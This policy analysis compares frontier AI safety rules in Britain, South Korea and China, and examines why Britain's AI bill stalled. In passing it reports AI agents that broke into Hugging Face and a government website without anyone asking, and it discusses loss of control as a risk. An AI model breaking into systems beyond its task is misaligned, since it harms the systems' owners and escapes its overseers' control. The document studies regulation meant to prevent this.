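| It sells access to a regulated IT provider, which builds a tool for the hospital | Yes, because the IT provider is itself a regulated organisation |
| It sells access to an unregulated software firm, which builds the tool | Probably not, because the supply to the hospital is indirect |
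| The hospital downloads an open-weight model | Doubtful, because the developer may have no dealings with the hospital |
| The developer tests a new model in its own laboratory and has no regulated customers | No, because it supplies no regulated organisation |

Smith is therefore right that a developer's location would not exempt it, but the clause would cover only developers that a regulator chose and that had the right kind of customer. Smith thinks the maker of an open-weight model could also count as a critical supplier. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement of direct supply, unless the new clause changes that requirement.

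The last row of the table matters most for safety, because the summer's incidents all began in testing or development. A large developer might already be designated a critical supplier because of an older model. Since regulators designate businesses rather than single products, inspectors might then also be able to ask about its unreleased models. Ministers should use the later regulations to settle whether inspectors have this power, because it determines whether the clause could have helped in July.

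The Cabinet Office named loss of control, one of the severe harms that a frontier safety rule should target, as a reason for strengthening the bill. But the bill protects networks and the services that depend on them, so it would probably not cover misuse that disrupts no network, such as getting a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. The trigger is also a poor match for frontier risk because it depends on who a company's customers are, not on what its model can do.

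No AI agent had yet caused a disaster when ministers tabled the clause. But they did so about three months after the Hugging Face incident, and after OpenAI had told the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. The clause is best understood as a response to these near misses. That is a reasonable way to legislate, because near misses are the least harmful warnings a government can get. However, the clause addresses the risk that had just been in the news, while older proposals for a frontier bill also covered AI that could help terrorists build weapons.

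Smith objects that the government introduced broad powers at the last stage for substantive amendments, leaving Monday 26 October as the only real chance for scrutiny. The complaint is fair, especially because the government leaves the detail to secondary legislation, which Parliament can usually only accept or reject as a whole.

The other objection is that regulation could make Britain lose early access to the best models. Smith cites Centre for the Governance of AI research finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law in force, so the 7% must have other causes, such as privacy rules, online safety rules or companies' commercial plans. Even if the EU's AI Act caused the whole difference between Britain and the EU, four releases in every hundred would be a modest sacrifice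 for a duty that prevented a serious accident, though a large one for a duty that only produced paperwork.

At the end of November 2026 the bill was still before Parliament.

### The committee's ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed official criticism of these arrangements on 18 November. Seven of its eleven members, including the chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party. The committee praised AISI but found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and listed ten gaps. The right-hand column below compares these gaps with the powers and aims that Smith and the Cabinet Office describe for the cyber security bill.

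| Gap | Would the AI clause help? |
|---|---|
| No definition of the harms and levels of risk that are acceptable | Unlikely |
| No statutory power to obtain access to models | Yes, for designated suppliers |
| No independent verification of companies' safety claims | Partly, through inspections and tests |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Only if the powers extend to unreleased models |
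| No duty to produce safety evidence before release | Partly, if officials require tests in time |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Probably, once ministers write the detailed rules |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Unclear |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Unlikely |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Unlikely |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Unlikely |

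Britain needs to close several of the gaps together. A right to examine a model is of little use if officials can't act on what they find. A power to stop a release is hard to use fairly if nobody has defined an unacceptable risk, because a company could reasonably object that officials had invented the standard after seeing its model. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, a decision now left largely to each developer.

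The gap on irreversible release mainly concerns open-weight models. AISI can test these without permission once they are public, but by then nobody can withdraw them. The committee notes that Chinese developers are publishing more and more of these models, which are cheap and easy to adopt. A British law would have little effect on a release in China, but it could set conditions for British companies that build products on the model.

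Whistleblower protection may matter more than most of the other items on the list. When a company tests a model in private, its staff are often the only people who know that something went wrong. A reporting duty is much harder to evade if an engineer can safely tell a regulator about an incident that managers left out of their reports.

The committee did not think any single law would be enough. It suggested five approaches that might all be necessary:

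- specific laws and regulations for known risks;
- a general legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a set of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a system violates;
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm;
- an international convention on AI safety.

The general duty is the most interesting of these for frontier models. Unlike a compute threshold, it would not go out of date, and a developer could not escape it by training a dangerous model more efficiently. But companies would have to guess what the duty required until a court or regulator told them, and enforcement only after an injury would be too late for the worst cases. The duty would be much stronger if combined with a power to demand evidence before release. Criminal penalties might deter some people from misusing a model, but they would do nothing about the July agents, which broke into systems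 without anyone asking them to.

The case for a law on severe risks does not depend on the committee's economic argument, which is weaker than its safety argument. The committee cites estimates that AI could raise the growth of British labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year. It translates this into up to £38 billion of extra annual output, but the bottom of that range would be worth only about £12 billion. It argues that Britain will not get these benefits unless people trust AI, and that recent incidents have damaged trust. This may be true of hospitals deciding whether to use an AI agent, but more than a thousand generative services have registered in China, and people there and elsewhere have taken up chatbots quickly without waiting for such a law.

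The committee asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together. The government would normally reply within two months, by mid-January 2027. Burnham's Manchester Compact, announced twelve days after the committee published its findings, touches on at least two of the gaps by calling for quick incident reporting and independent checks on developers. The committee has also asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.

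## Why the British bill stalled

No minister has fully explained why Labour's promised law on powerful AI models never appeared, so outsiders have to rely on timing, partial answers in Parliament and anonymous briefings to newspapers. Timing is the firmest evidence. Ministers softened the promise in July 2024, missed their own target of late 2024, had put the bill off by February 2025, widened it in June 2025 and left it out of the King's Speech in May 2026. This sequence alone weakens several of the seven main explanations, because they cite causes that came after some of the delays they are meant to explain.

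### Waiting for Washington

The best-known explanation is that ministers held the bill back to please Donald Trump, who won the US presidential election in November 2024. Anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian this in February 2025. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) also read the delay as a possible move towards the Trump administration's approach to technology. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, suspected something similar. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that her committee asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether the lack of a bill was a response to attacks on European regulation by Vice President JD Vance and Elon Musk.

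British policy changed soon after Trump's victory, and on more than this bill, as would be expected if ministers were following Washington. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, still expected to legislate within a year. In February 2025 Britain and the United States both declined to sign a pledge on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris, where Vance criticised "excessive regulation". The same month the government renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. Kyle's department replied to Onwurah that it was still refining its proposals and would hold a consultation "in due course".

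That is decent circumstantial evidence for the explanation in early 2025, although a government that wanted growth might have done the same things anyway. The explanation can't account for the softer wording of July 2024, which came almost four months before the US election.

Fear of defying the White House also does not explain the delay well in 2026, because US policy changed. On 2 June Trump set up a process for reviewing new frontier models before release. Two peers described it differently two days later, according to the debate transcript republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2026). Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, said it compelled developers to submit their models. Lord Taylor treated it as voluntary and wanted Britain to go further with a compulsory version. On either account, a British testing law would no longer have looked like defiance of the White House, but ministers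 did not revive their bill.

By 2026 Britain had a different reason to be careful with Washington. American export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw its public model Fable and a restricted version of its model Mythos. In July Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, said the United States had recently delayed British access to advanced models. Even a minister who disliked Trump's view of regulation could want to avoid a quarrel with the government that controls access to these models. But no minister has publicly given this as a reason for dropping the bill.

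### The copyright dispute

AI developers train models on books, articles, music and pictures, often without asking the owners. The law firm Pinsent Masons traces the British dispute over this practice to 2023, when the Conservative government retreated from plans to loosen copyright law for developers after the creative industries objected. Ministers then tried to get the two sides to agree a voluntary code, but the talks collapsed in 2024.

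Labour inherited the dispute over copyright and AI, which resurfaced during debate on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a bill on other uses of data. Peers repeatedly amended it to force AI companies to disclose what they had trained on. MPs resisted, agreeing with the government that copyright and AI needed a separate process covering the whole subject. Ministers therefore needed another bill to deal with copyright. They planned a larger, "comprehensive" AI bill that could do so, but in *UK delays AI bill at pivotal moment* (2025), Hockley noted reports suggesting that it would not be ready until the following summer.

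The bill was widened and delayed at the same time, which makes copyright a convincing explanation for the mid-2025 delay. Only six weeks earlier, Vallance had told lawmakers that the law would focus on superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work) and leave out anything that existing regulators already covered, according to Hersey (2025) in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*. A bill that narrow had no obvious place for copyright. Ministers apparently had not settled what the law was for, which made it easier for the more prominent copyright dispute to dominate it.

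Combining AI safety and copyright in one bill was a mistake if the government wanted a safety law soon. Disclosure of training data would help authors and musicians claim payment, so developers have a financial reason to resist it, and any compromise has to satisfy both groups. A duty to submit models for safety testing raises none of those issues. When the copyright issue proved slow to resolve, ministers could have gone back to the short bill.

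By June 2026 they had produced neither. Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that content owners and AI developers had already signed 274 commercial licences, so the claim that licensing was impossible had "always been false". Lord Black, deputy chairman of the Telegraph newspaper group, asked only that companies reveal who runs the programs that copy material from websites, and why. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, said she feared she would not "do justice to the topic of copyright". The dispute explains why the 2025 bill grew and was delayed, but not why the safety part disappeared as well.

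### Growth and American investment

Baroness Alexander gave a simpler explanation for her own party's hesitation: "the UK fears impeding growth". Her explanation predicts caution at every stage, whoever is in office, and fits more of the record than the others.

In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan by Matt Clifford, an adviser to both Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer. In a Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *42 Lord Clement-Jones debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, Baroness Kidron said ministers had accepted all 50 of its recommendations at least in part. She did not doubt that ministers wanted to make Britain welcoming to AI companies, but was less sure how this would benefit British citizens. According to Jackson, the plan made little mention of safety. A year later, ministers asked 19 regulators to publish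 plans for enabling safe innovation with AI.

The government has also tried hard to attract investment. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July 2026 that AI growth zones, where the state speeds up planning and permits for data centres, had supported more than £28 billion of private investment (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He said he had also negotiated to bring 100,000 AI processors to Britain. Byrne pointed out that many of the companies benefiting from the zones were American.

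Britain and the United States signed a non-binding technology agreement during Trump's state visit in September 2025. It covered cooperation on AI, including between the two countries' testing institutes. Ministers had already put the bill off twice by then, but the agreement probably made them less willing to bring the bill back, since imposing a new legal duty on American developers after signing it would have been awkward.

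The growth explanation is weak because it would be consistent with almost any delay. It also has to assume an indirect harm, since a law on a handful of developers would put no direct duties on most British businesses. The worry must be that American companies would respond by investing elsewhere or withholding their models. Jackson cites a Microsoft report that estimated a five-year delay in rolling out AI across Britain would cost more than £150 billion. That figure is of little use in judging a safety law, because Microsoft sells AI and nobody had proposed a test that takes five years.

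### How often companies hold models back

The evidence on whether companies withhold models is better. The figures Smith cites against the cyber security clause come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares availability in the EU and Britain with availability in the United States, and infers the most likely reason for each delay or absence from public sources.

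The shares of delayed or withheld releases, 11% for the EU and 7% for Britain, amount to roughly

0.11 × 375 ≈ 41 releases in the EU, and

0.07 × 375 ≈ 26 in Britain.

The dataset contains 68 such cases, apparently counting each market separately. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine mainly to factors such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

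Most of the regulatory cases involve data protection law, especially how it applies to training on personal data. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, but EU regulators enforced them more aggressively and took longer to clarify how they applied to language models. So part of the gap between 7% and 11% probably reflects how regulators behaved rather than what the statutes require.

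Britain has had no frontier AI law, so the British figure can't measure the effect of one. The EU figure is only slightly more useful. The study finds no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed releases, but the Act's rules on general-purpose models had applied for just ten months of the period, and the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Releases after that date will provide the first real evidence on an enforceable frontier law.

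A simple percentage also counts a minor model the same as the best one. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest on a standard index of capability. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though software developers in the EU got access at the same time as Americans. Meta delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in Britain, more than twice the average for all four companies, so the average partly reflects one company's choices. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four delayed or withheld a public release in either market.

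This evidence gives ministers little reason to fear that a frontier law would deprive Britain of the best models. Some delay would be intentional, because a test before release is useful only if the company waits for the result. Delay would be worrying only if it lasted longer than the testing, and the study includes no such case.

### What the companies asked for

If industry resistance had been holding back the bill, it should have become easier to pass once developers asked for regulation. In September 2026, OpenAI changed its position and asked the US Congress for binding national rules (Euronews, *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules*, 2026). Its proposed requirements include testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory pre-deployment evaluations (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before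 it adjourns*, 2026). The duties would depend on a model's capabilities.

A month after that call to American legislators, OpenAI and Anthropic both urged British lawmakers at a parliamentary session to regulate AI (InternetUA, *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ*, 2026, a Ukrainian report based on one in Wired). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind had given evidence on 13 October, straight after former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

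These statements make it hard for ministers to argue in late 2026 that all the leading developers oppose a law, though support from OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't commit Google or Meta. The statements are weaker evidence about earlier years, since OpenAI declared its support four months after the King's Speech left the bill out. Companies can also easily support regulation in general before anyone has published a draft with penalties. A large company may even gain from rules that it can already meet but smaller rivals can't.

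### Access that depends on goodwill

On 8 July Narayan gave MPs the fullest defence of having no statute. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, had asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI could not make companies hand over their models. Narayan answered that he cared more about the outcome than the method. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had used the law to obtain models before release. He said Britain was the only other country that could examine the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and that it had this access through "capability, not statute". He said any change had to be judged by whether it would put that access at risk.

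He did not quite say that a law would drive the companies away, and he did not rule out a statute later. But his argument works only if compulsion might damage cooperation, and his two facts don't establish that. They show that goodwill has been enough to get access, but not what compulsion would do, because no country in his comparison had tried it.

Maynard also doubted that the access was as good as Narayan suggested. He said AISI could not verify that the safeguards in the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it had only interim results from a compressed testing period. Narayan disputed the criticism and offered the committee more detail. By October, officials had spent weeks negotiating to keep any access.

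The government's conduct is the best evidence against this explanation. In October it sought legal powers over AI companies through the cyber security bill, which ministers would probably not have done if they believed such powers would end cooperation. Labour had also promised in 2024 to give the voluntary commitments legal force, when AISI was already relying on them. The fear of losing access may well be sincere, but it looks more like a reason not to legislate in 2026 than the original cause of the delay.

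### Little leverage over foreign developers

Narayan also argued that Britain has few means of forcing foreign companies to do anything. He blamed 15 years of failure by the British state and technology sector for the lack of large domestic developers, and said this limited "the policy space". When Maynard observed that Britain could not stop the release of dangerous models, Narayan agreed and added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either. He wanted Britain to concentrate on withstanding attacks.

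The argument is strong for open-weight models from China. It is much weaker for American companies that sell to British customers, because a government can set conditions on access to its market. The EU and South Korea both impose duties on foreign developers this way. Lord Black gave a British example in the Lords debate. The day before, Google had said it would give publishers more control over the use of their work worldwide, after Britain's competition regulator imposed binding requirements on its search service. The case shows that a British rule can change what an American company does outside Britain, though a newer AI company might respond differently, since Google's search business in Britain is large and long established.

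Limited leverage also doesn't explain a change of policy, because American companies already dominated frontier AI when Labour made its promise in June 2024. The spread of strong Chinese open-weight models since then gives ministers more reason to doubt that a law would be enough, and it helps explain why Burnham prefers an international agreement. It doesn't explain why the government failed to introduce a short testing bill in 2024.

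### New ministers and an abolished department

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025. *The stakes are too high* (2025), an opinion article in PoliticsHome, described her arrival as a "unique opportunity" to deliver the bill at last. But a change of minister can also make a bill less likely, because a new minister has to learn the subject, may not share a predecessor's priorities and feels less embarrassed about dropping a predecessor's promise.

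Ministerial turnover can't explain the bill's first two delays, because both happened under Kyle, its main advocate. It could have contributed between September 2025 and May 2026, when the comprehensive bill was dropped, but no public evidence shows that Kendall made that decision or that Kyle would have decided differently.

Burnham's arrival and the abolition of the science and technology department came later still, in July 2026, two months after the King's Speech. The reorganisation may have taken up officials' time that autumn, but it did not stop the government from legislating on AI. Narayan kept responsibility for AI and joined the Cabinet, and within three months the government had proposed new powers over AI companies in the cyber security bill.

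### No disaster

In 2024 and 2025, no AI system had caused harm severe enough to make the government prioritise a bill, and bills without that kind of pressure are less likely to get parliamentary time. If Britain is following the usual pattern of passing safety laws after disasters, each serious incident should make legislation more likely, and the legislation should address whatever went wrong.

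Ministers' view of the odds may also help explain why the bill stalled. Maynard quoted *AI Scenarios 2030*, a report by AISI, the department and outside experts, which warned of "potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. Narayan called that scenario "pretty low-probability", though serious enough to prepare for because of its scale. Politicians often find it hard to spend time on such a risk when they also have more probable ones to deal with.

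Events in 2026 support part of this account, since the summer's agent incidents led to the cyber security clause. Breese says pressure also came from the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) recounts that Burnham's "tipping point" warning followed a letter from AISI and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system. Two days after the warning, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of similar attacks.

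Burnham responded to the incidents by proposing an international agreement, but no frontier bill. So far, incidents have led to attention, money and a narrow amendment. A far worse one might lead to a full law, and Barker thinks Burnham's timetable could change dramatically. But the lack of a disaster can't fully explain why the bill stalled, since Labour promised it when no disaster had happened.

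### South Korea as a check

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act during an impeachment, without an AI disaster, and seven weeks after Trump's election. Like Britain, it relies on trade with the United States and on powerful models from American companies. American trade associations also lobbied there for lighter legal obligations. So none of these conditions is enough by itself to prevent a country from legislating.

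The comparison most weakens the explanations based on leverage and political upheaval. South Korea still put duties on foreign developers, and its ministry kept to the Act's start date even after Trump took office. But the ministry also held back fines and most investigations, so American pressure may have more effect on how strictly a country enforces its law than on whether it has one.

There are several reasons not to push the comparison further:

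- The South Korean Act mainly promotes industry, so companies and lawmakers who disliked regulation had something to gain from it. Labour's short bill offered them nothing similar.
- Most of the bargaining in the Assembly was over before the political crisis began. Britain had not even published a consultation.
- Opposition members held a majority in the Assembly and had introduced most of the bills. In Britain the government largely controls the Commons timetable, so a hesitant minister can hold up a law that many members want.
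- South Korea's frontier duty covered no existing model when it took effect, according to the government. A British duty to submit models for testing would have affected the leading American companies at once.

The last difference weakens the comparison on American alignment in particular. South Korea gave Washington little to object to.

### The causes in each year

Several explanations can be true at once, and the main one changes from one decision to the next.

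| Period | Decision | Best-supported explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | Softer promise, then no bill | Caution about growth, and a proposal that ministers had not settled | Low |
| Early 2025 | Short bill put off | Alignment with the United States | Moderate |
| June 2025 | Bigger bill with a later date | Copyright | High for the scope, moderate for the delay |
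| September 2025 to May 2026 | No frontier bill in the King's Speech | Growth strategy, perhaps helped by the change of minister | Moderate for growth, low for the minister |
| July to December 2026 | International agreement first | Reliance on voluntary access and doubts about leverage | Moderate |

The reasons for the delay are least certain for 2024 because ministers published so little that year. The fight over the data bill had not yet reached its height, and a new government with many other bills may have left this one until it was ready. If so, the initial delay was routine, and the political obstacles came later.

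The evidence that Britain delayed the bill in early 2025 to align with the United States comes largely from anonymous sources. This report rates that explanation as moderately supported because Britain's other decisions that February are also consistent with it. Copyright is the best-supported explanation, since the government's position in the data bill dispute committed it to a separate process on copyright, and the bill then grew to include one.

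Ministers' reasons for the last period are on the record. It is harder to judge whether those reasons drove the policy or were found later to justify it, since both arguments applied equally well in 2024, when the same party promised a law.

Growth is probably the most important cause, because it made each of the others harder to resist. A government that badly wanted the law could have kept copyright out of it, accepted some American irritation and brought the short bill back in 2026, when Washington had begun its own reviews and OpenAI was asking for rules. The easiest time to pass it was probably autumn 2024, when Labour had a new majority and a recent manifesto promise. A bill that only made existing testing agreements binding would have required little that companies had not already agreed to do.

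## The three countries compared on the same tests

Statutes are easier to compare when they all have to deal with the same model. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 2 trillion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens, which takes

6 × (2 × 10¹²) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The model's training run used three times as much compute as South Korea's threshold, about the same as a frontier training run in 2026. The company's own tests show that the model can help an amateur break into a hospital's computer network. The company, which earns $10 billion a year, still plans to sell the model to the public in December 2026 as an agent that operates the customer's computer.

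The danger is realistic. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites an October 2026 warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, that rogue actors are interested in using AI for reconnaissance and attacks.

### One model in three countries

**South Korea.** According to Cooley, the AI Basic Act covers an American developer with no office in South Korea if its systems affect users or markets there. The developer then has to appoint a domestic representative and tell customers that the product runs on AI. It doesn't need permission to train the model.

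Before release, the developer itself makes the first judgement on whether Article 32 applies. The model easily meets the conditions on compute and advanced technology, and its ability to help attack hospitals should also meet the condition on broad and serious effects. The ministry's guidelines cover "reasonably foreseeable" risks, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the developer could hardly call this danger unforeseeable after seeing these test results. If the developer decides that Article 32 applies, it must assess and reduce the risks, but it can launch at once and submit its documents up to three months later.

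If a customer uses the agent to shut down a hospital's computers, the draft safety notice gives the developer 24 hours from learning of the incident to report it to the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT). BSA (2026) points out that a developer may not hear about an incident unless the business running the system tells it, and that the draft doesn't say which company has to report.

MSIT can inspect the developer and order it to suspend the service. But during the grace period, the ministry plans to investigate only exceptional cases that cause serious social problems, such as fatal accidents, according to Digital Today. That would probably include a death at the hospital but not the theft of a company's designs. If the developer defied an order, the maximum fine would be 30 million won, about one minute of its revenue, compared with $300 million under the EU's maximum of 3% of revenue.

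In China, a Chinese developer doesn't need approval for the training run, though the rules on training data apply because it means to offer the model to the public. Before launch, the company must pass generative AI registration. Officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) get test accounts with the extra filters off, so they could discover what the model can do to a hospital network. But none of the 31 listed risks is about cyberattacks, so the model could pass even if it can carry out such an attack.

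After the attack, the CAC could suspend the service. The duties to stop forbidden output, correct the model and report to the authorities might also apply, although officials wrote them with illegal content in mind. Under the AI rules, the company risks a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, for failing to file its algorithm, but it could lose access to the whole Chinese public. The duty to verify users' identities might also help the police find the attacker, though it mostly serves other purposes.

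**China, with a foreign developer.** A foreign company that wants to serve the mainland public faces the same registration, and the authorities can block its service if it doesn't register. A company that doesn't seek Chinese customers has no duties, and no Chinese official examines its model. A criminal abroad could still use the agent against a Chinese hospital, because registration only controls who may serve the Chinese market.

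In Britain, the American developer has no duty under any frontier AI law before training, before release or after the attack, so it faces no penalty under such a law. The AI Security Institute (AISI) would probably ask to test the model and might well find the danger, but it could only advise the company to wait.

The proposed AI clause in the cyber security bill might not change this, because it applies only if the developer supplies a regulated organisation, and this agent is a consumer product. The hospital may already be subject to cyber security regulations, so it could have legal duties over the attack even though the developer had none.

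### Changing one fact at a time

In each column of this table, one fact about the model or its use is different.

| Rules | The company uses the model only internally | The company publishes the weights | A smaller model has the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's Article 32 | Probably fall away | Apply, but no order can recall the copies | Fall away |
| South Korea's labelling rules | Fall away | Apply mainly to businesses that build services on it | Unchanged |
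| China's filing and registration | Fall away | Apply mainly to whoever runs a public service on it | Unchanged |
| AISI testing | Only by agreement | Possible without agreement, but only after release | Only by agreement |
| Britain's cyber clause, if passed | Applies only if the developer is already a designated supplier | Doubtful | Unchanged |

The largest gap is in regulating models that developers use internally. Models can cause harm before release, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. South Korea could close most of its gap by applying Article 32 to anyone who trains a model above the threshold, whether or not they offer it to others.

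If the company publishes the weights, Article 32 still formally applies, but its most useful parts become ineffective. The company can't monitor incidents on computers it has no connection to. MSIT could in principle order the company not to publish, but only if the ministry learned of the plan in time. A Chinese developer would have to register the export under the temporary rules, and would get an automatic licence under the draft rules.

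The smaller model affects only South Korea's safety duty. Suppose a rival gets the same hacking ability from 500 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is about half the South Korean threshold, so Article 32 doesn't apply to the rival's model, even though it is just as useful to an attacker. The EU would still presume that the model poses systemic risk. The Chinese and British arrangements are unaffected because they depend on a service's audience, a developer's consent or a developer's customers.

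This may not take long to happen. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could match the original model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP after

log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 years.

ITIF calls compute thresholds blunt, and this case is stronger evidence for that criticism than any complaint about paperwork. Kim Sung-won's bill on designating high-risk models would address this problem directly.

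### Seven sets of rules and six tests

This table applies the two tests of aim (target and priority) and the four tests of strength to the main instruments.

| Instrument | Target: severe harm? | Priority: before the harm? | Trigger | Timing | Powers | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Article 32 | Yes, loosely defined | Yes | Compute and two other conditions | Whole life cycle, but filing can follow release | Inspections and orders | 30 million won for defying an order, on hold |
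| South Korea, rest of the Act | No | Partly | Generative AI or a listed use | Mostly before or at sale | Inspections and orders | Up to 30 million won, on hold |
| China, algorithm filing | No | Mixed | Audience | After launch | Demand data, suspend | Up to 100,000 yuan, suspended updates |
| China, registration | No | Not meaningful | Audience | Before launch | Test without filters, withhold approval | No launch, or suspension |
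| China, voluntary severe-risk frameworks | Yes | Yes | None in law | Varies | None | None |
| Britain, AISI testing | Yes | Yes | Developer's agreement | Before release where possible | None | None |
| Britain, proposed cyber clause | Partly | Yes, after near misses | Designation as a critical supplier | Left to later rules | Inspections and tests | Planned, amount unsettled |

Article 32 is the only provision that is binding today and passes both tests of aim. Its pass on the target test could be challenged because the decree's wording is broad, but a company could not meet the duty by checking for rude answers.

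For registration, the entry under "priority" is "not meaningful" because the measures don't address AI catastrophe. China adopted them before any such catastrophe, but it makes little sense to call them early for a harm they don't cover. The entry under "target" is "no", based on the questions companies have to prepare and the cases the CAC has pursued. "Partly" is also arguable, because officials may treat a hacking tool as a danger to national security.

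AISI and the Chinese frameworks have entries under "target" because they explicitly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Neither is anticipatory safety regulation, since companies can decline to take part. AISI is stronger in practice because its staff test models from the leading American developers.

The cyber clause is rated "partly" because it addresses loss of control but not misuse that leaves networks untouched. A South Korean bill proposed in July 2026 by Chae Hyun-il of the Democratic Party and colleagues has a similar focus. It would require public bodies to vet the security of AI systems and control their access before using them, according to 안. Both proposals would protect some likely victims, but neither would require an assessment of what a model can do before its release.

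### How other comparisons differ

Most published comparisons leave out at least one of the three countries. Park covers all three and groups them differently from the table. He puts Britain with China, as countries that regulate AI by context or sector, and South Korea with the EU, as jurisdictions with "horizontal" laws that apply the same rules across many uses.

Park's grouping is a reasonable description of how the laws are organised, but it is a poor predictor of how they would apply to the invented model. Park puts China and the United Kingdom together, yet the CAC can keep the agent off the Chinese market, while no British official has that power in Britain. The labels also fit frontier rules awkwardly. Chinese registration applies to a public chatbot whatever its users do with it, and Article 32 covers only a few models, if any.

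Park's main objection to horizontal laws is that AI harms vary by field and are hard to separate from the older harms in each one. That objection is strong for hiring and medicine, but much weaker for a single model that can attack a hospital, a bank and a power company. His advice to rely on industry standards instead of vague legal terms would help with Article 32, where "most advanced technology" badly needs a definition.

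News coverage in January 2026 was more favourable to South Korea than the results in the table. Semafor's *South Korea poised to trump EU in AI safety laws* (2026) suggested that the country could become the global leader in AI safety regulation because the EU was pausing some of its restrictions. But the delay of up to 16 months that Park describes applied to the EU's rules on high-risk uses, not those on general-purpose models. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* repeats the South Korean officials' claim to be first, although the EU's duties came earlier.

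The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025) compares South Korea with the EU and Japan. It dates from July 2025, before MSIT drafted the decree with the compute threshold, and it takes its definition of an AI system under EU law from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which legislators later replaced. Its entries are therefore worth checking against the final texts.

The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* finds that the EU, the United States and China share the goal of balancing AI's benefits and risks but differ in philosophy, institutions and priorities. Almost every government would endorse that goal, so the table compares provisions rather than stated aims.

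### Is China's gate more of a safety regime than South Korea's duty?

The strongest argument for China's approach is its practical effect. The invented agent has to wait in China until officials are satisfied, but can go on sale in South Korea the same day. More than 1,200 services have completed Chinese registration, while South Korea's Article 32 covered no models when it took effect, according to the government. China's regulator already has staff, procedures and companies used to obeying it, which take years to build, and adding questions about cyberattacks to its existing test could take only months.

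South Korea's spending plans strengthen that case. MSIT intends to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion won (about $20 million) on AI safety and trust, according to figures obtained by the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports these figures and puts the gap at 224 times. With that safety budget, the ministry will struggle to check a frontier developer's risk assessment, let alone test the model itself.

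However, of the two requirements, only South Korea's makes anyone look for the relevant danger. A Chinese developer could spend months improving its model's answers on history and politics, receive approval, and launch a tool that can shut down a hospital. The approval could even do harm if customers took it as evidence that the agent was safe. China's approval requirement also has a drawback that South Korea's duty doesn't, because the power to block dangerous models also lets the state control what safe models say.

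South Korea could also partly fix its weak sanctions without new legislation. MSIT can already order a suspension, and it set the filing deadline in its own guidelines, so it could change them to require documents before release. Higher fines would need a legislative amendment. Lee recommends phasing in enforcement with larger penalties instead of extending the grace period.

Some invented numbers help to show the trade-off. The chance that a system stops a dangerous model is the chance that someone finds the danger, multiplied by the chance that the finding prevents release. Suppose Chinese officials have a 10% chance of noticing a danger they aren't looking for, and a 90% chance of stopping the launch if they do. Suppose South Korean developers find 80% of dangers, but only 10% of those findings prevent a release:

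China: 0.10 × 0.90 = 9%

South Korea: 0.80 × 0.10 = 8%

The two results are too close, and the inputs too uncertain, to rank the countries. Either system could reach 72% by raising its weaker number to the other country's level. To do that, China would have to look for different dangers, and South Korea would have to act on what developers find.

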